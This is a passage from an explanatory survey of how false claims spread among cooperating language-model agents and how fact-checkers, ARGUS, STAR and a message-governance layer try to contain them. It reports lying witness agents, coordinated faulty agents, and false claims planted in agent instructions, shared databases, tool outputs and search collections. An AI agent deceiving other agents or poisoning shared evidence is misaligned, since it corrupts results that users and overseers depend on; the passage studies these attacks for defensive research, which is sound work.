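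Still, repetition can't be the main reason the group failed. About 85% of the final gap in true majorities was already present after the agents had read the testimony but before they began discussion. Discussion then raised false majorities in the lying runs by another 15.83 points. Merging relayed messages could have reduced that increase, but Yan and colleagues didn't test such a defense.

The stories allow for at most one unreliable witness, and Yan and colleagues checked that every lying run left exactly two consistent accounts. Here, either Hannah is lying and the turnip is in the pantry, or Lucas is unreliable and it is in the bottle. Each account rests on one root, so even perfect root counting could not have found the turnip. By the rules of the task, "unknown" was then the defensible answer, so the fall in true majorities looks worse than it is. The clear failures are the 43.33%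 of runs in which the group settled on the false place. Some honest agents had last seen the object there, which made the lie more plausible but was not evidence of where the object ended up.

Removing the liar after its testimony barely helped. In a follow-up with GPT-5.5, the key witness left after testifying, before the discussion. When it had said nothing relevant, the other four agents reached a true majority in 93 of 120 runs. When it had given false testimony, they did so in only 37, close to the result when the liar stayed. In the last round, 273 agents still cited the lie and 197 adopted it. A defense that cuts off a lying agent therefore also has to deal with what the agent has already said.

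Yan and colleagues also added three observers with no evidence of their own. When the observers only read the finished discussion and voted, they reached a false majority in 18 runs, compared with 51 for the participants, but a true majority in 32, compared with 31. When they joined the discussion, false majorities across the whole group fell by 90%, and true majorities fell too. The observers cited both testimonies and rarely adopted either. The testimonies were tied, and someone would have had to check the pantry to settle the matter, so withholding judgment was reasonable. It would also be useful wherever a wrong answer does more harm than no answer.

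## Checking claims against outside sources

Many groups of agents in practical use can check a claim against a register, a web page or a calculation, unlike the agents in the turnip stories, who couldn't look in the pantry. A fact-checking agent takes another agent's claim, looks for outside evidence on it and returns a verdict. In the bridge briefing, it would check the reader's message before the analyst saw it, by looking up the year the bridge opened.

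### From a message to a verdict

Suppose the reader writes, "It opened in 1973, carries four lanes and is the handsomest bridge in the city." The fact-checking agent first picks out the claims that evidence could settle, so it drops the remark about looks. This step can miss a claim that looks like advice, such as "replacement can wait". The agent then rewrites the other two claims so that each names the bridge instead of "it". The checker in *DeepFact* (2026), built for long research reports, reads the whole report for context before it searches.

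The agent then writes search queries. If it pastes in the claim that the bridge opened in 1973, a search that matches words will favor pages containing "1973". Asking when the bridge opened avoids this. Some claims need several linked queries. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) gives the invented example that the founder of Acme was born in France. The agent has to learn that Mira founded Acme, that Mira was born in Alder, and that Alder is in France. If it never asks where Alder is, it has two true passages that don't settle the claim.

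Retrieval ranks passages by how well they match each query. Keyword search looks for shared words, and embedding search compares numerical representations of meaning. Pavlíček and colleagues merge the two rankings, reorder the merged list with another model and give the judge at most eight passages. If the register entry ranks ninth, the judge gets eight passages about bridges but not the date.

The judge, usually a language model, checks for entailment and answers "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information". The register's "Opened to traffic in 1937" should produce "refuted". But a judge can give the wrong verdict even when it has the right evidence. Pavlíček and colleagues describe a claim that Labor Day is incapable of honoring workers' contributions. Retrieval found a sentence that says the opposite, and the judge's written reasoning correctly concluded that the claim was false,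 but the judge still entered "supported" as its verdict.

The agent returns the verdict with the passage and its source, so that the analyst or a person can look at the evidence. Software can also test whether the verdict fits the evidence. In the Labor Day case, a validation rule changed the verdict to "not enough information" because the judge had marked no passage as supporting the claim. The new verdict was still wrong, even though the evidence was complete. In the briefing, the same failure would leave the year 1973 unconfirmed for the analyst, even though the checker had the register entry in its files.

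Finally, the agent has to act on the verdict. It can annotate the message, leaving 1973 in place and adding that the register gives 1937, or correct it by replacing the year. An annotation lets the analyst see both years, but the analyst may still use the wrong one. A correction prevents that, but if the verdict is mistaken, it puts a new falsehood into the reader's message. Both come too late if the analyst has already used the year to work out an age, unless the system also undoes the work based on that year.

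### How errors compound

Each step can fail even when the others succeed. Suppose splitting a message into claims succeeds 95% of the time, retrieval 85% and judgment 90%, independently of each other. The share of claims that get through all three steps correctly is

0.95 × 0.85 × 0.90 ≈ 0.727,

or about 73%. For a message with five such claims, the chance of handling all five correctly is only about 20%.

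In practice, the steps are unlikely to fail independently, since an obscure claim is often hard both to look up and to judge. This has a limited effect, because with these success rates, the share of claims for which every step succeeds must lie between 70%, if no claim fails at more than one step, and 85%, if every claim that fails at another step also fails at retrieval.

The calculation is more useful for deciding what to improve. Perfect judgment would raise the 73% to about 81%, and perfect retrieval would raise it to 85.5%. To make this comparison, a builder needs the success rate of each step, not just a single accuracy figure.

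Pavlíček and colleagues traced the evidence for 293 benchmark claims from the document store to the verdict, using a 9-billion-parameter model. In small stores where almost any search would succeed, one search delivered complete evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. Yet the system answered "not enough information" for 34 claims that the benchmarks label true or false, even though the judge had complete evidence for 33 of them. The judge abstained on 15 of those 33, and the validation rules overturned its definite verdict on the other 18. On real-world claims, the rules lowered accuracy by six points, to 65.0%.

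When the same system searched the full collections, including some twenty million Wikipedia passages, accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points. Pavlíček and colleagues tried controllers that asked follow-up questions and an agent that chose its own searches, but neither recovered the loss. In the small stores, these methods had already used two to nine times as many model calls without a consistent gain. More elaborate search therefore doesn't reliably make up for missing evidence, at least with a model of this size.

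### How accurate checkers are now

Much of the recent work uses AVeriTeC, a set of 4,568 real claims from 50 fact-checking organizations. *ClaimCheck* (2025) compares systems' verdicts on the 500 claims in AVeriTeC's development set. GPT-4o without search got 53.2% right, while InFact, a retrieval system built on the same model, got 72.4%. HerO, another retrieval system, got 75.2% with Llama 3.1 70B. Retrieval helped on these claims, but both retrieval systems still got about a quarter of the verdicts wrong.

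Scores are much lower when the evidence has to be right too. *Team HUMANE at AVeriTeC 2025* (2025) explains that the year's contest counted a correct verdict only if the system's evidence covered enough of the facts in the reference evidence. *AIC CTU@FEVER 8* (2025) describes the winner, which scored 0.33 on 1,000 new claims and took 54 seconds per claim. The contest allowed only open models on modest hardware, and a system would presumably lose points for finding different but equally good evidence. Even so, checking a message with ten claims one at a time would delay the briefing by nine minutes at that speed.

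A checker's accuracy in one subject is a poor guide to its accuracy in another. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) tested systems on four sets of claims. The system that did best on biomedical claims scored 0.700 on them but only 0.315 on social-media claims about the climate, on a scale from 0 to 1 that weights each verdict type equally. Replacing the retrieved evidence with the annotators' evidence raised accuracy by 14 to 22 points across models, which is consistent with the loss Pavlíček and colleagues measured in large collections.

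Bad evidence can also make a system less accurate than no evidence would. On the climate claims, retrieved passages lowered the accuracy of the language models that Usmanova and colleagues tested. The most accurate system, at 61.8%, was given only the claims. It had probably learned which wordings tend to go with which verdict, so a good score on such a test doesn't prove that a system checks claims against evidence.

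In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna and Yan (2025) tested 15 models on more than 6,000 political claims that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had already judged. Web search alone brought only moderate gains. Searching PolitiFact's summaries instead raised a balanced accuracy score by 233% on average. Those summaries largely contain the answers, so the result is encouraging for claims that a person has already checked. It provides little evidence about unchecked claims, such as the year a city bridge opened.

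Most of these measurements come from small models or models current in 2024 or 2025. Newer models may well judge evidence better, but that doesn't help when the search fails to find the relevant register entry.

### ARGUS: correcting messages in transit

The checkers described so far take one claim at a time. Inside a group, a checker also has to choose which messages to read and get other agents to accept its corrections. *Goal-Aware Identification and Rectification of Misinformation in Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Mi and colleagues, 2025) introduces ARGUS, a checker that does both, and a benchmark called MisinfoTask.

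MisinfoTask contains 108 tasks for groups of three to six agents, such as planning how a country could raise its share of renewable energy. GPT-4o drafted the tasks, and people filtered them. Each task comes with one false claim that a well-trained model should recognize as false, four to eight persuasive arguments for it, and the corresponding truths. Li and colleagues planted the false claim in one agent's instructions, in the agents' shared document database, or in a tool's output. A model then scored the final result from 0 to 10 on how closely it matched what the false claim was meant to achieve, a measure they call misinformation toxicity. The attacks raised average toxicity from 1.28 to 4.71, and the reported share of successful tasks fell from 87.47% to 67.70%.

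ARGUS treats the group as a graph in which the agents are nodes and the channels between them are directed links. Before the first round there are no messages to judge by, so it scores each channel by how many of the shortest routes between agents run through it. The briefing's chain goes from planner to reader to analyst to writer to editor. The channel from reader to analyst lies on six routes, because the planner and the reader both need it to reach each of the last three agents. The channel from analyst to writer also lies on six, and the first and last channels lie on four each. ARGUS first selects each agent's highest-scoring outgoing channel, to cover many senders, and then fills any remaining places by score.

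A corrective agent reads the messages on the chosen channels. When a message looks deliberately misleading, the agent writes down the false conclusion it seems to push toward. The "goal" in the paper's title is the aim of the falsehood, not of the user's task. Before the next round, ARGUS scores each channel again. Similarity between the channel's messages and the inferred goals counts for 60% of the score, and the channel's position and number of messages count for 20% each. If the inferred goal is to make the bridge look modern, the channel that carries "decades of service left" should score high, even though that sentence contains no date.

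The corrective agent checks each sentence of a message for factual errors, gaps in logic and vague wording. It compares what it finds with the model's own knowledge and rewrites the faulty parts. It explains what was wrong and why, keeps whatever was valid and matches the tone of the message, so that the receiver is more likely to accept the correction. The reader's sentence might become, "The bridge looks modern, but it opened in 1937, not 1973."

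The table gives averages over the three attacks.

| Model | Toxicity under attack | Toxicity with ARGUS | Success under attack | Success with ARGUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 5.22 | 3.43 | 67.43% | 78.43% |
| GPT-4o | 4.90 | 3.51 | 67.07% | 76.96% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 4.59 | 3.25 | 80.72% | 84.33% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 4.12 | 3.40 | 67.98% | 72.41% |

Li and colleagues report ARGUS's average reduction in toxicity as both 28.17% and 38.24%. The lower figure compares toxicity with and without ARGUS. The higher figure matches the share of the attack's effect that ARGUS removed, so by that measure more than 60% of the effect remained. Telling the agents to check themselves lowered toxicity much less, by 0.15 to 0.54 points depending on the model.

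The arrangement of the agents mattered less than earlier studies of faulty agents might suggest. Li and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3 to compare a chain, a group in which every agent could write to every other, and arrangements that the planning agent chose. The attacks did considerable harm in all of them, and ARGUS reduced that harm each time. The type of task made a clearer difference. With GPT-4o agents, ARGUS brought toxicity down to 1.96 on factual comparison tasks, but only to 3.46 on conceptual reasoning tasks.

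ARGUS watched all but one of the group's channels in these tests, so the results don't show how well it would work if it could read only a few messages. ARGUS also lost most of its benefit without the rescoring between rounds, which is surprising when the choice of channels leaves out only one. Removing the rescoring may also have removed the use of the inferred goals, or the one unwatched channel may matter a lot in groups that have only two or three channels.

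In another test, the corrective agent received the true facts for each task, but average toxicity fell only from 3.40 to 3.21. Lack of knowledge was not the main obstacle here, as expected, since Li and colleagues had chosen falsehoods that models should recognize. Much of the remaining harm probably came from corrections that arrived late or that the other agents didn't accept. Supplying the facts could help far more when the model doesn't already know them.

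### Sentence-level rectification against cooperating agents

Faulty agents can do more damage when they support each other. In *Defending LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems Against Cooperative Attacks with Sentence-Level Rectification* (Luo, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), groups of five agents, two of them faulty, discussed multiple-choice questions for three rounds and then voted. Each faulty agent read its partner's latest message, endorsed the argument if it was strong, and otherwise offered a new argument for the same wrong answer. Without a defense, the groups answered 35.67% of questions correctly when the faulty agents worked separately and 30.33% when they cooperated.

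The defense, called STAR, works as follows after each round:

1. Software splits every agent's message into sentences.
2. A model labels each sentence true or false, gives its confidence from 0 to 1 and writes a correction for each false one.
3. Software adds up the confidence values of the sentences labeled false. If an agent's total exceeds 0.3, STAR treats the agent as suspicious.
4. STAR adds the corrections to the suspicious agents' messages before the others read them, leaving the sentences that passed. It also excludes those agents from the final vote.

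The next table shows how often the groups answered correctly when the faulty agents cooperated, averaged over Qwen-Plus, GPT-5-Nano and GPT-3.5-Turbo. MMLU tests general knowledge, CSQA tests common sense and LogiQA tests logical inference. The row for added reviewers shows results for the method of Huang and colleagues. G-Safeguard cuts the links of agents that a trained classifier flags as risky.

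| Defense | MMLU | CSQA | LogiQA | Tokens used, relative to no defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 25.9% | 18.2% | 1.00 |
| Added reviewers | 58.3% | 43.9% | 27.6% | 1.40 |
| ARGUS | 62.5% | 47.1% | 33.4% | 7.66 |
| G-Safeguard | 71.3% | 49.2% | 57.3% | not given |
| STAR | 80.9% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 2.03 |

STAR raised the share of correct answers by an average of 36.76 percentage points across both kinds of attack. It did about as well in groups of seven with three faulty agents. Correcting the messages mattered more than excluding agents from the vote. Against cooperating agents, average accuracy over all models and tests was 69.6% for the full method, 62.7% without the exclusion and 42.5% without the corrections. G-Safeguard did slightly better than STAR on LogiQA, perhaps because an invalid argument can consist entirely of true sentences.

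The low threshold is a concern because an agent loses its vote if the checker labels even one sentence false with a confidence of 0.4, and a long message gives the checker more chances to do so. Luo and colleagues report that STAR caught over 70% of the faulty agents, but this figure doesn't count honest agents flagged by mistake. STAR could flag up to three agents per round, although only two were faulty.

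STAR's checker receives the question as well as the sentences, so it can work out the answer itself. On multiple-choice questions, some of the gain may come from adding another honest agent and giving it control over the others' messages. Having the checker answer the questions alone would show how large this effect is.

### Memory, documents and calculations

Both ARGUS and STAR check claims against what the checking model learned in training. This requires no search and works for widely known facts. But the model may never have learned an obscure fact, such as the opening year of one city bridge, and then it has no basis for rejecting a false year such as 1973. Its knowledge can also be out of date, which can lead it to replace true claims with false ones. If the city closed two of the bridge's four lanes last month and the reader correctly reports that two are open, a corrective agent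 that learned "four lanes" may change the report to say four. Li and colleagues acknowledge that time-sensitive information will probably need other defenses, and Luo and colleagues plan to add outside knowledge to STAR.

Retrieved documents can cover new and obscure facts, but they are subject to the search errors described above. Calculations and other tool checks are the most dependable where they apply, because a program gives the same result every time and anyone can rerun it. If the analyst writes in 2026 that a bridge opened in 1973 is thirty years old, subtracting the years exposes the error. But the same subtraction would confirm "a little over fifty", even though 1973 is the wrong year.

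In *Toward Verifiable Misinformation Detection*, Cui, Huang and colleagues (2025) describe an agent, built on GPT-4o, that plans which claims to check and then uses web search, a list of source ratings and a program for calculations. They removed each tool in turn and measured accuracy on FakeNewsNet, which contains real and fake news articles, and LIAR, which contains political statements with six degrees of truth.

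| Version | FakeNewsNet | LIAR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 85.1% | 60.6% |
| All tools | 89.7% | 65.7% |
| Without web search | 86.1% | 61.5% |
| Without source ratings | 87.3% | 63.7% |
| Without calculations | 89.2% | 64.9% |

Together, the tools added only about five points. Search contributed the most and calculation very little, presumably because few of these items depend on arithmetic. GPT-4o's training data may have included some of these articles and statements, in which case the test understates the value of search for new claims.

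For the briefing, it makes sense to calculate whatever can be calculated and look up the rest. The model's own knowledge is best used as a reason to check a claim again. If the checker suspects the year is wrong, it should consult the register before changing anything.

### Poisoned and missing evidence

These checks assume that the evidence is sound. Someone who wants 1973 in the briefing can publish false documents, add them to the collection the checker searches, or push them up the search results. They can also flood the results so that the correct document is hard to find. Wei and colleagues found proposals for defending against fabricated evidence and against planted documents aimed at a particular claim, but none that directly address manipulated search rankings, suppressed evidence or planted documents that work across many topics.

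A checker is especially exposed to planted documents when it searches the same collection as the agents it checks. If the reader got 1973 from a planted document, the checker may retrieve the same document and report that the claim is supported. Correcting the agents' messages also leaves the false text in the collection. ARGUS reduced toxicity by 20.38% when the falsehood was in the shared database, compared with 35.95% when it was in a tool's output. One likely reason is that agents could keep retrieving the false text after ARGUS had corrected a message.

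Using several independent sources helps against both errors and attacks. If each of three sources has a 10% chance of being wrong, and they err independently, the chance that at least two are wrong is 2.8%. To be independent, the sources must trace back to different original evidence. Wei and colleagues also describe a strategy called isolate-then-aggregate, in which the model works from each document separately and the system then combines the results, so a planted document can't affect how the model reads the others. The strategy works only if most of the retrieved documents are sound.

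Search results also mix official records with anonymous posts, a different weakness that source ratings address. Cui and colleagues put 2,847 sources into three tiers, with government agencies, academic institutions and established news organizations at the top. When pieces of evidence conflict, their agent keeps the one from the better-rated source. In the briefing, the agent would choose the city register's year over a blog's, which is usually right. But a rating describes a source in general, and a good register can contain a misprint. If the agent drops the blog's year, nobody will notice the conflict that might have exposed the misprint. Keeping both years in the record, with their ratings, seems safer.

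When the checker finds too little evidence to decide, it should abstain by returning "not enough information", and the briefing can call the year unconfirmed. A search that finds nothing about the bridge doesn't show that the reader is wrong, because the only record may be on paper, or someone may have suppressed it. Current checkers are bad at this, both abstaining when they have enough evidence and giving verdicts when they don't. Pavlíček and colleagues tested a small model that abstained in 15 cases despite having complete evidence. They also report that no system in the second AVeriTeC contest scored above 0.1 on claims with insufficient or conflicting evidence. Until checkers improve, "not enough information" is a good reason to have someone look at the claim, but weak evidence that the sources contain nothing about it.

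## Deciding which claims to check, block or send back

Checking every claim would greatly slow a group of agents, so a builder has to choose which claims to check and what to do with those that fail. Both choices depend on how fast a false claim would otherwise spread.

### A model of the spread

Xie and colleagues model how one false claim spreads in rounds, using three quantities:

- β (beta), the transmission probability, is the chance that an agent that has adopted the claim leads a given reader of its messages to adopt it in one round.
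- δ (delta), the recovery rate, is the chance that an agent drops the claim in one round, for example because it corrects itself or sees a check.
- *A* is the message graph written as a table. An entry is 1 if the agent in that row reads the agent in that column, and 0 otherwise.

Let *s*ᵢ(*t*) be the probability that agent *i* holds the claim in round *t*. An agent that holds it keeps it with probability 1 − δ. For an agent that doesn't, each agent it reads gets one chance to pass the claim on. If β is 0.5 and the writer reads two agents that both believe the wrong year, the chance that the writer adopts it is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5, or 75%. In general,

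*s*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = (1 − δ) *s*ᵢ(*t*) + (1 − *s*ᵢ(*t*)) × [1 − ∏ (1 − β *s*ⱼ(*t*))],

where the product runs over all agents *j* that agent *i* reads.

At the start, all these probabilities are small, so their products with each other are negligible. What remains is

*s*(*t* + 1) ≈ [(1 − δ)*I* + β*A*] *s*(*t*),

where *s* lists the probabilities for all agents and *I* is the identity matrix. In the long run, multiplying by *A* again and again changes the size of the list by a roughly constant factor, the spectral radius *r*, which is the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues of *A*. The claim's growth factor per round is therefore 1 − δ + β*r*. It exceeds 1, and the claim spreads, when β*r* > δ. *Spectral Methods in Complex Systems* (2025) gives the same threshold for epidemics in networks.

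*r* is 4 for five agents that all read each other and 2 for a coordinator that exchanges messages with four workers. In a test with five agents in all-to-all discussion, Xie and colleagues estimated β at 0.37 and δ at 0.025, so β*r* was 1.48, far above the threshold.

That test tracked a random codeword and counted an agent as infected if its output contained the codeword, so it measured copying, which is simpler than belief. The fitted curves were typically off from the observed share of infected agents by 3 to 7 percentage points. When Xie and colleagues fitted the model to runs with real false claims, it was typically off by about 17 points.

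A defense can lower β by stopping or flagging a claim before others read it, or raise δ by getting agents to drop a claim they already hold. Removing links would lower *r*, but agents need links to compare answers. Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, calculate this trade-off for 32 agents that are each right 65% of the time. Each agent needs answers from at least 16 others, plus its own, for a majority vote to be right 90% of the time. At the exposure per link they assume, no network with that many links stays below the threshold if more than about 52% of exposed agents adopt the false claim. Checking claims lowers that percentage, so it can let agents keep the links they need while the network stays below the threshold.

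The calculation assumes that the agents' answers are independent and that each added link increases exposure. Niu and colleagues show that if each sender instead divides a fixed amount of influence among its readers, the number of links doesn't affect the threshold.

### Why a chain can look safe

In a one-way chain, *r* is zero because no message returns to an agent that has already passed it on. β*r* therefore can't exceed δ, and by the threshold, a false claim shouldn't spread. Yet in the test with a codeword, it reached 92% of the agents in a five-agent chain. Xie and colleagues don't comment on this conflict, though they call their criterion a heuristic and not a calibrated predictor of risk.

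The conflict arises because the spectral radius describes long-run growth, while a chain finishes after a few steps. With the chain's fitted β of 0.92, the reader's wrong year would reach the editor through three hand-offs with probability 0.92³, or about 78%, even if each agent had only one chance to pass it on.

Niu and colleagues state their threshold only for irreducible groups, in which messages can get from every agent to every other, directly or through intermediaries. A one-way chain is not irreducible. In *Epidemic threshold in directed networks*, Li, Wang and Van Mieghem (2013) found that the spectral radius falls as more links become one-way. This raises the epidemic threshold, but it doesn't show that one-way workflows are safe. For a chain, a builder should multiply the transmission probabilities along the path to the final result. Lowering β still helps a lot. At β = 0.3, the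 wrong year would reach the editor less than 3% of the time.

### The governance layer

The defense that Xie and colleagues built is a program they call a governance layer. It reads every message before delivery and leaves the links between agents as they are. It also keeps a lineage graph in which each claim is either confirmed or unverified, and it treats new claims as untrusted. A message goes through these steps:

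1. A language model splits the message into atomic claims.
2. A small entailment model compares each claim with the confirmed claims in the graph. It labels the claim green if they support it, red if they contradict it and yellow if they do neither.
3. A policy determines which yellow claims to verify. The low-intervention policy verifies none. The balanced policy verifies those from agents that collect, summarize or decide. The strict policy verifies all of them.
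4. To verify a claim, the layer retrieves outside evidence and a language model judges it. A claim that proves true becomes green, and one that proves false becomes red. If the evidence doesn't settle the matter, the claim stays yellow.
5. If no claim is red, the layer delivers the message, with warnings on the yellow claims. If any claim is red, it holds back the whole message and returns the rejected claims to the sender, with the conflicting evidence and an instruction to rewrite.
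6. The rewritten message goes through the same steps, up to a fixed number of retries. After that, the layer leaves out the claims that are still red. It passes on yellow ones with a high-risk warning but doesn't confirm them.

The balanced policy focuses on central agents because errors there spread furthest. In a star network built with the LangGraph framework, a false claim infected 100% of the group when planted at the coordinator and 9.7% when planted at a worker.

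Suppose the reader in the bridge briefing reports that the bridge opened in 1973 and carries four lanes, and the graph has no confirmed claim about the bridge. Both claims are yellow. Under the low-intervention policy, the analyst gets both with a warning and may still calculate the bridge's age from the wrong year.

The balanced policy also lets the reader's message through unchecked, because the reader only goes over documents. The layer would check the writer, which combines the material, but the writer's draft may include only the conclusion that replacement can wait, without a year to look up.

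Under the strict policy, the layer finds the register entry, marks the year red and returns the whole message to the reader with the entry attached. The reader changes the year to 1937, and the layer confirms it and delivers the message. If the reader keeps sending 1973 until the retries run out, the analyst receives the lane count without a year.

Once the layer has confirmed 1937, it can block any later message that gives 1973, with no need for another search. It may miss the same error in "a little over fifty years old", because the entailment model would need the current year and would have to subtract.

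### Tests on three frameworks

Xie and colleagues tested the layer with groups of four agents in three multi-agent software frameworks. The agents formed a chain in MetaGPT, an all-to-all discussion in AutoGen and a star in LangGraph. (Microsoft has since archived AutoGen, as Krishnamaneni (2026) notes in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*.) The tasks were data analysis, mathematics and general knowledge questions. In each run, one message introduced a false claim to the group, either stated plainly or presented as authoritative in one of two ways.

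Without a defense, false claims stated plainly rarely reached the final result, but those presented as authoritative did in 77% to 100% of runs in five of the six frameworks that Xie and colleagues attacked.

Each defense has two reported outcomes. A run is uninfected if its final result is free of the false claim, and it is a safe completion if that result is also usable. Under self-reflection, each agent reviews its own message before sending it. AGrail judges whole messages, and the control-flow guard checks whether one agent may hand control to another. The first two columns of the table give the published averages, and the last two are averages of the published figures for authoritative claims only.

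| Defense | Uninfected, all runs | Safe completion, all runs | Uninfected, authoritative claims | Safe completion, authoritative claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-intervention policy | 89% | 88% | 86% | 84% |
| Balanced policy | 93% | 91% | 90% | 89% |
| Strict policy | 94% | 93% | 93% | 91% |
| Self-reflection | 32% | 32% | 6% | 6% |
| AGrail | 79% | 11% | 69% | 1% |
| Control-flow guard | 76% | 16% | 68% | 2% |

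Nearly all of self-reflection's 32% comes from plain claims, which seldom needed a defense. It barely helped against authoritative claims, so the overall averages understate the layer's advantage.

Some individual results were also weaker than the averages. On LangGraph, the low-intervention policy kept only 58.3% of runs uninfected against one of the authoritative versions. Against the other, all three policies reached 76.7%, so verifying more claims brought no improvement. The strict policy did much better than the low-intervention policy on data analysis (98.9% vs. 83.1%) but slightly worse on general knowledge questions (89.4% vs. 92.8%). It also used almost three times as many tokens per safe completion.

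Xie and colleagues designed the layer to lower β and raise δ. When they fitted the model to runs on LangGraph and AutoGen, they found only the first effect:

| Framework and policy | β | δ | β*r* − δ | Agents holding the claim at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph, no defense | 0.42 | 0.08 | 0.65 | 80% |
| LangGraph, low-intervention | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 18% |
| LangGraph, strict | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 4% |
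| AutoGen, no defense | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.68 | 76% |
| AutoGen, low-intervention | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.15 | 17% |
| AutoGen, strict | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.15 | 8% |

The fall in δ may mean little, because few recoveries can be measured when few agents adopt a claim. But β*r* stayed above δ in every row, so by the model's criterion the claim could still have spread. The layer seems to have slowed the claim enough for the group to finish before it spread widely, though a much longer project might give it time to spread.

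A different defense, from *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Jamshidi, 2026), combined claim checks with trust weights and the isolation of unreliable agents. It lowered the reproduction number, roughly how many further adoptions each adoption causes, from 1.08 to 0.81, which is below the threshold of 1. The result doesn't show how much of the drop came from the claim checks.

### Uninfected but unusable results

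AGrail and the control-flow guard kept more than two thirds of the runs with authoritative claims uninfected, but almost none of those runs produced anything usable. Both defenses act on more than the false claim. When AGrail judges a message unsafe, it replaces the whole message with a placeholder. In the briefing, the analyst would lose everything else the reader found along with the wrong year. The control-flow guard can reject the hand-off itself and look for another permitted route, so the next agent may never get its turn. The briefing would then omit 1973, but it would be empty or unfinished.

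AGrail also stopped useful work even when there was little to defend against. With plain claims on AutoGen, 96.7% of runs using self-reflection completed the task safely. AGrail kept all of its runs uninfected but completed only 8.3%. Xie and colleagues had adapted both methods from other uses, so these results are a poor basis for judging the original tools. They still show why the share of uninfected runs is misleading by itself, since a defense that blocked every message would score 100%.

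Safe completion corrects for this, but it can still miss the removal of a true statement, because a briefing can be usable and free of the false claim without that statement. Xie and colleagues planted a false claim in every run and didn't measure how often the layer blocked true ones.

### Detection without blocking

To find out which parts of the layer matter, Xie and colleagues removed them in turn under the strict policy:

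| Version | Uninfected runs |
|---|---|
| Without splitting messages into claims | 40.0% |
| Without screening and verification | 14.4% |
| Without blocking or return to the sender | 3.1% |
| No defense | 2.2% |

The version without blocking still looked for false claims, and it used more tokens than any other version in the comparison. But it let the messages through to the other agents, and the result was hardly better than with no defense. Kawada and Kellis similarly found that models often use answers they have themselves judged wrong. A builder who can add only a detector should at least connect it to something that stops the message.

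This makes the low-intervention policy's 89% puzzling, because that policy verifies nothing. If the lineage graph started empty, every claim would be yellow, and the layer would never block anything. The warnings on yellow claims may have helped, but the 3.1% is little evidence that warnings alone could have such a large effect. More likely, the graph already contained confirmed facts that contradicted the planted claims. In that case, the policy takes little work only for a group that already has trusted facts about its task.

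The strict and balanced policies had a similar advantage because they verified claims against a knowledge base that Xie and colleagues had built themselves. The search failures that lower the accuracy of fact-checkers on large collections would probably lower these results too.

### Spending a limited number of checks

The three labels resemble the best policy in a simpler setting that Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) analyze in *When to Trust the Cheap Check*. A system has a cheap check that gives each answer a score and an expensive check that settles whether the answer is right. Suppose an expensive check costs 1 unit, passing on a false claim costs 20 and blocking a true one costs 5. If the cheap check gives a claim a probability *p* of being true, the expected costs are

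- 20(1 − *p*) for delivering it unchecked,
- 5*p* for blocking it unchecked, and
- 1 for checking it.

The best choice is to deliver a claim when *p* is above 95%, block it when *p* is below 20%, and check it in between. Kiyani and colleagues prove that some policy with two such thresholds is always optimal if the scores are calibrated, meaning, for example, that 70% of the claims with a score of 0.7 are true. Calibrated scores can still be of little use if most of them fall between the thresholds, because the system then has to check most claims.

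Their algorithm doesn't assume calibration and adjusts the thresholds as results come in. It also sends a small random share of the clear cases to the thorough check, because otherwise a system that wrongly accepted almost everything would have no way to detect the error. The algorithm solved 43.1% of small Sudoku puzzles with an average of 2.87 thorough checks per puzzle, while checking every step solved 44.2% with 5.32. The reduction in thorough checks was smaller on the hardest mathematics problems, where the quick scores were less decisive. Xie and colleagues' layer doesn't randomly check green and red claims in this way, and adding such checks would be a sensible improvement.

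One option is to use the remaining checks on cases where agents disagree. Krishnamaneni calculated when this works for nine agents that vote yes or no. Each agent is normally wrong 20% of the time, but in one case out of ten the agents share bad evidence and are wrong more often. The checker is wrong 2% of the time and can check about a quarter of the cases.

| Share of agents that the bad evidence misleads | Error with no checks | Checking close votes | Checking at random | Checking where the expected gain is largest |
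|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11.57% | 7.93% | 9.06% | 7.93% |
| 90% | 11.75% | 9.98% | 9.41% | 6.73% |

When the bad evidence misleads 90% of the agents, they often all agree on the wrong answer. More than 24% of unanimous votes are then wrong, and it is best to check the unanimous votes first. A real group doesn't know these percentages, but it may know where its claims came from. If all the agents that answer 1973 rely on the same register entry, their agreement is a reason to check that entry early.

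### When the layer has confirmed a false claim

The layer judges new claims against those it has already confirmed, so a wrong confirmation does more harm than an ordinary mistake. Suppose a misprinted web page leads the layer to confirm 1973. When the second reader reports the correct year, 1937, from the newspaper, the layer marks it red and returns the message with 1973 as the conflicting claim. If the reader keeps reporting 1937, the layer eventually leaves it out. The error can also spread, because the layer confirms any new claim it judges to follow from the confirmed ones.

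Xie and colleagues chose a cautious entailment model for the first screening to reduce this risk. On human-labeled claims, it gave a green label to 2.3% of those the evidence didn't support, compared with 20.5% for GPT-4o-mini. However, only 80% of its green labels were correct. The published percentages are consistent with a test of 52 claims, in which the model gave five green labels and got one wrong. That is too few to estimate how often the layer would confirm a false claim in a long project.

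An attacker who understood the layer could try to get a false claim confirmed early, so that the layer would then block the true one. The tests don't cover this, because the planted message was fixed in advance and the attacker never reacted to the layer. The high containment rates therefore apply to attackers that don't adapt.

A system should be able to reopen a confirmed claim when evidence contradicts it. *TRACE* (2026) describes a way to do this for agents' shared memory. A model looks for earlier statements that a later observation may have undermined, and a second check compares each pair with the original observations. If the check finds the two incompatible, the system stops using the older statement. The newer statement still has to pass its own checks. Both steps depend on a model's judgment, so they can miss a conflict.

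If the layer withdraws the year 1973, it also has to deal with the conclusions other agents drew from it. Returning a message to its sender works only before delivery. After that, a program can follow the recorded links from the year to the bridge's age, and from there to the advice that replacement can wait. *Grounded Continuation* (2026) does this without calling a language model, in time proportional to the number of recorded arguments and links. However, a language model must first turn each message into a record, and the method can't follow any link missed in that step.

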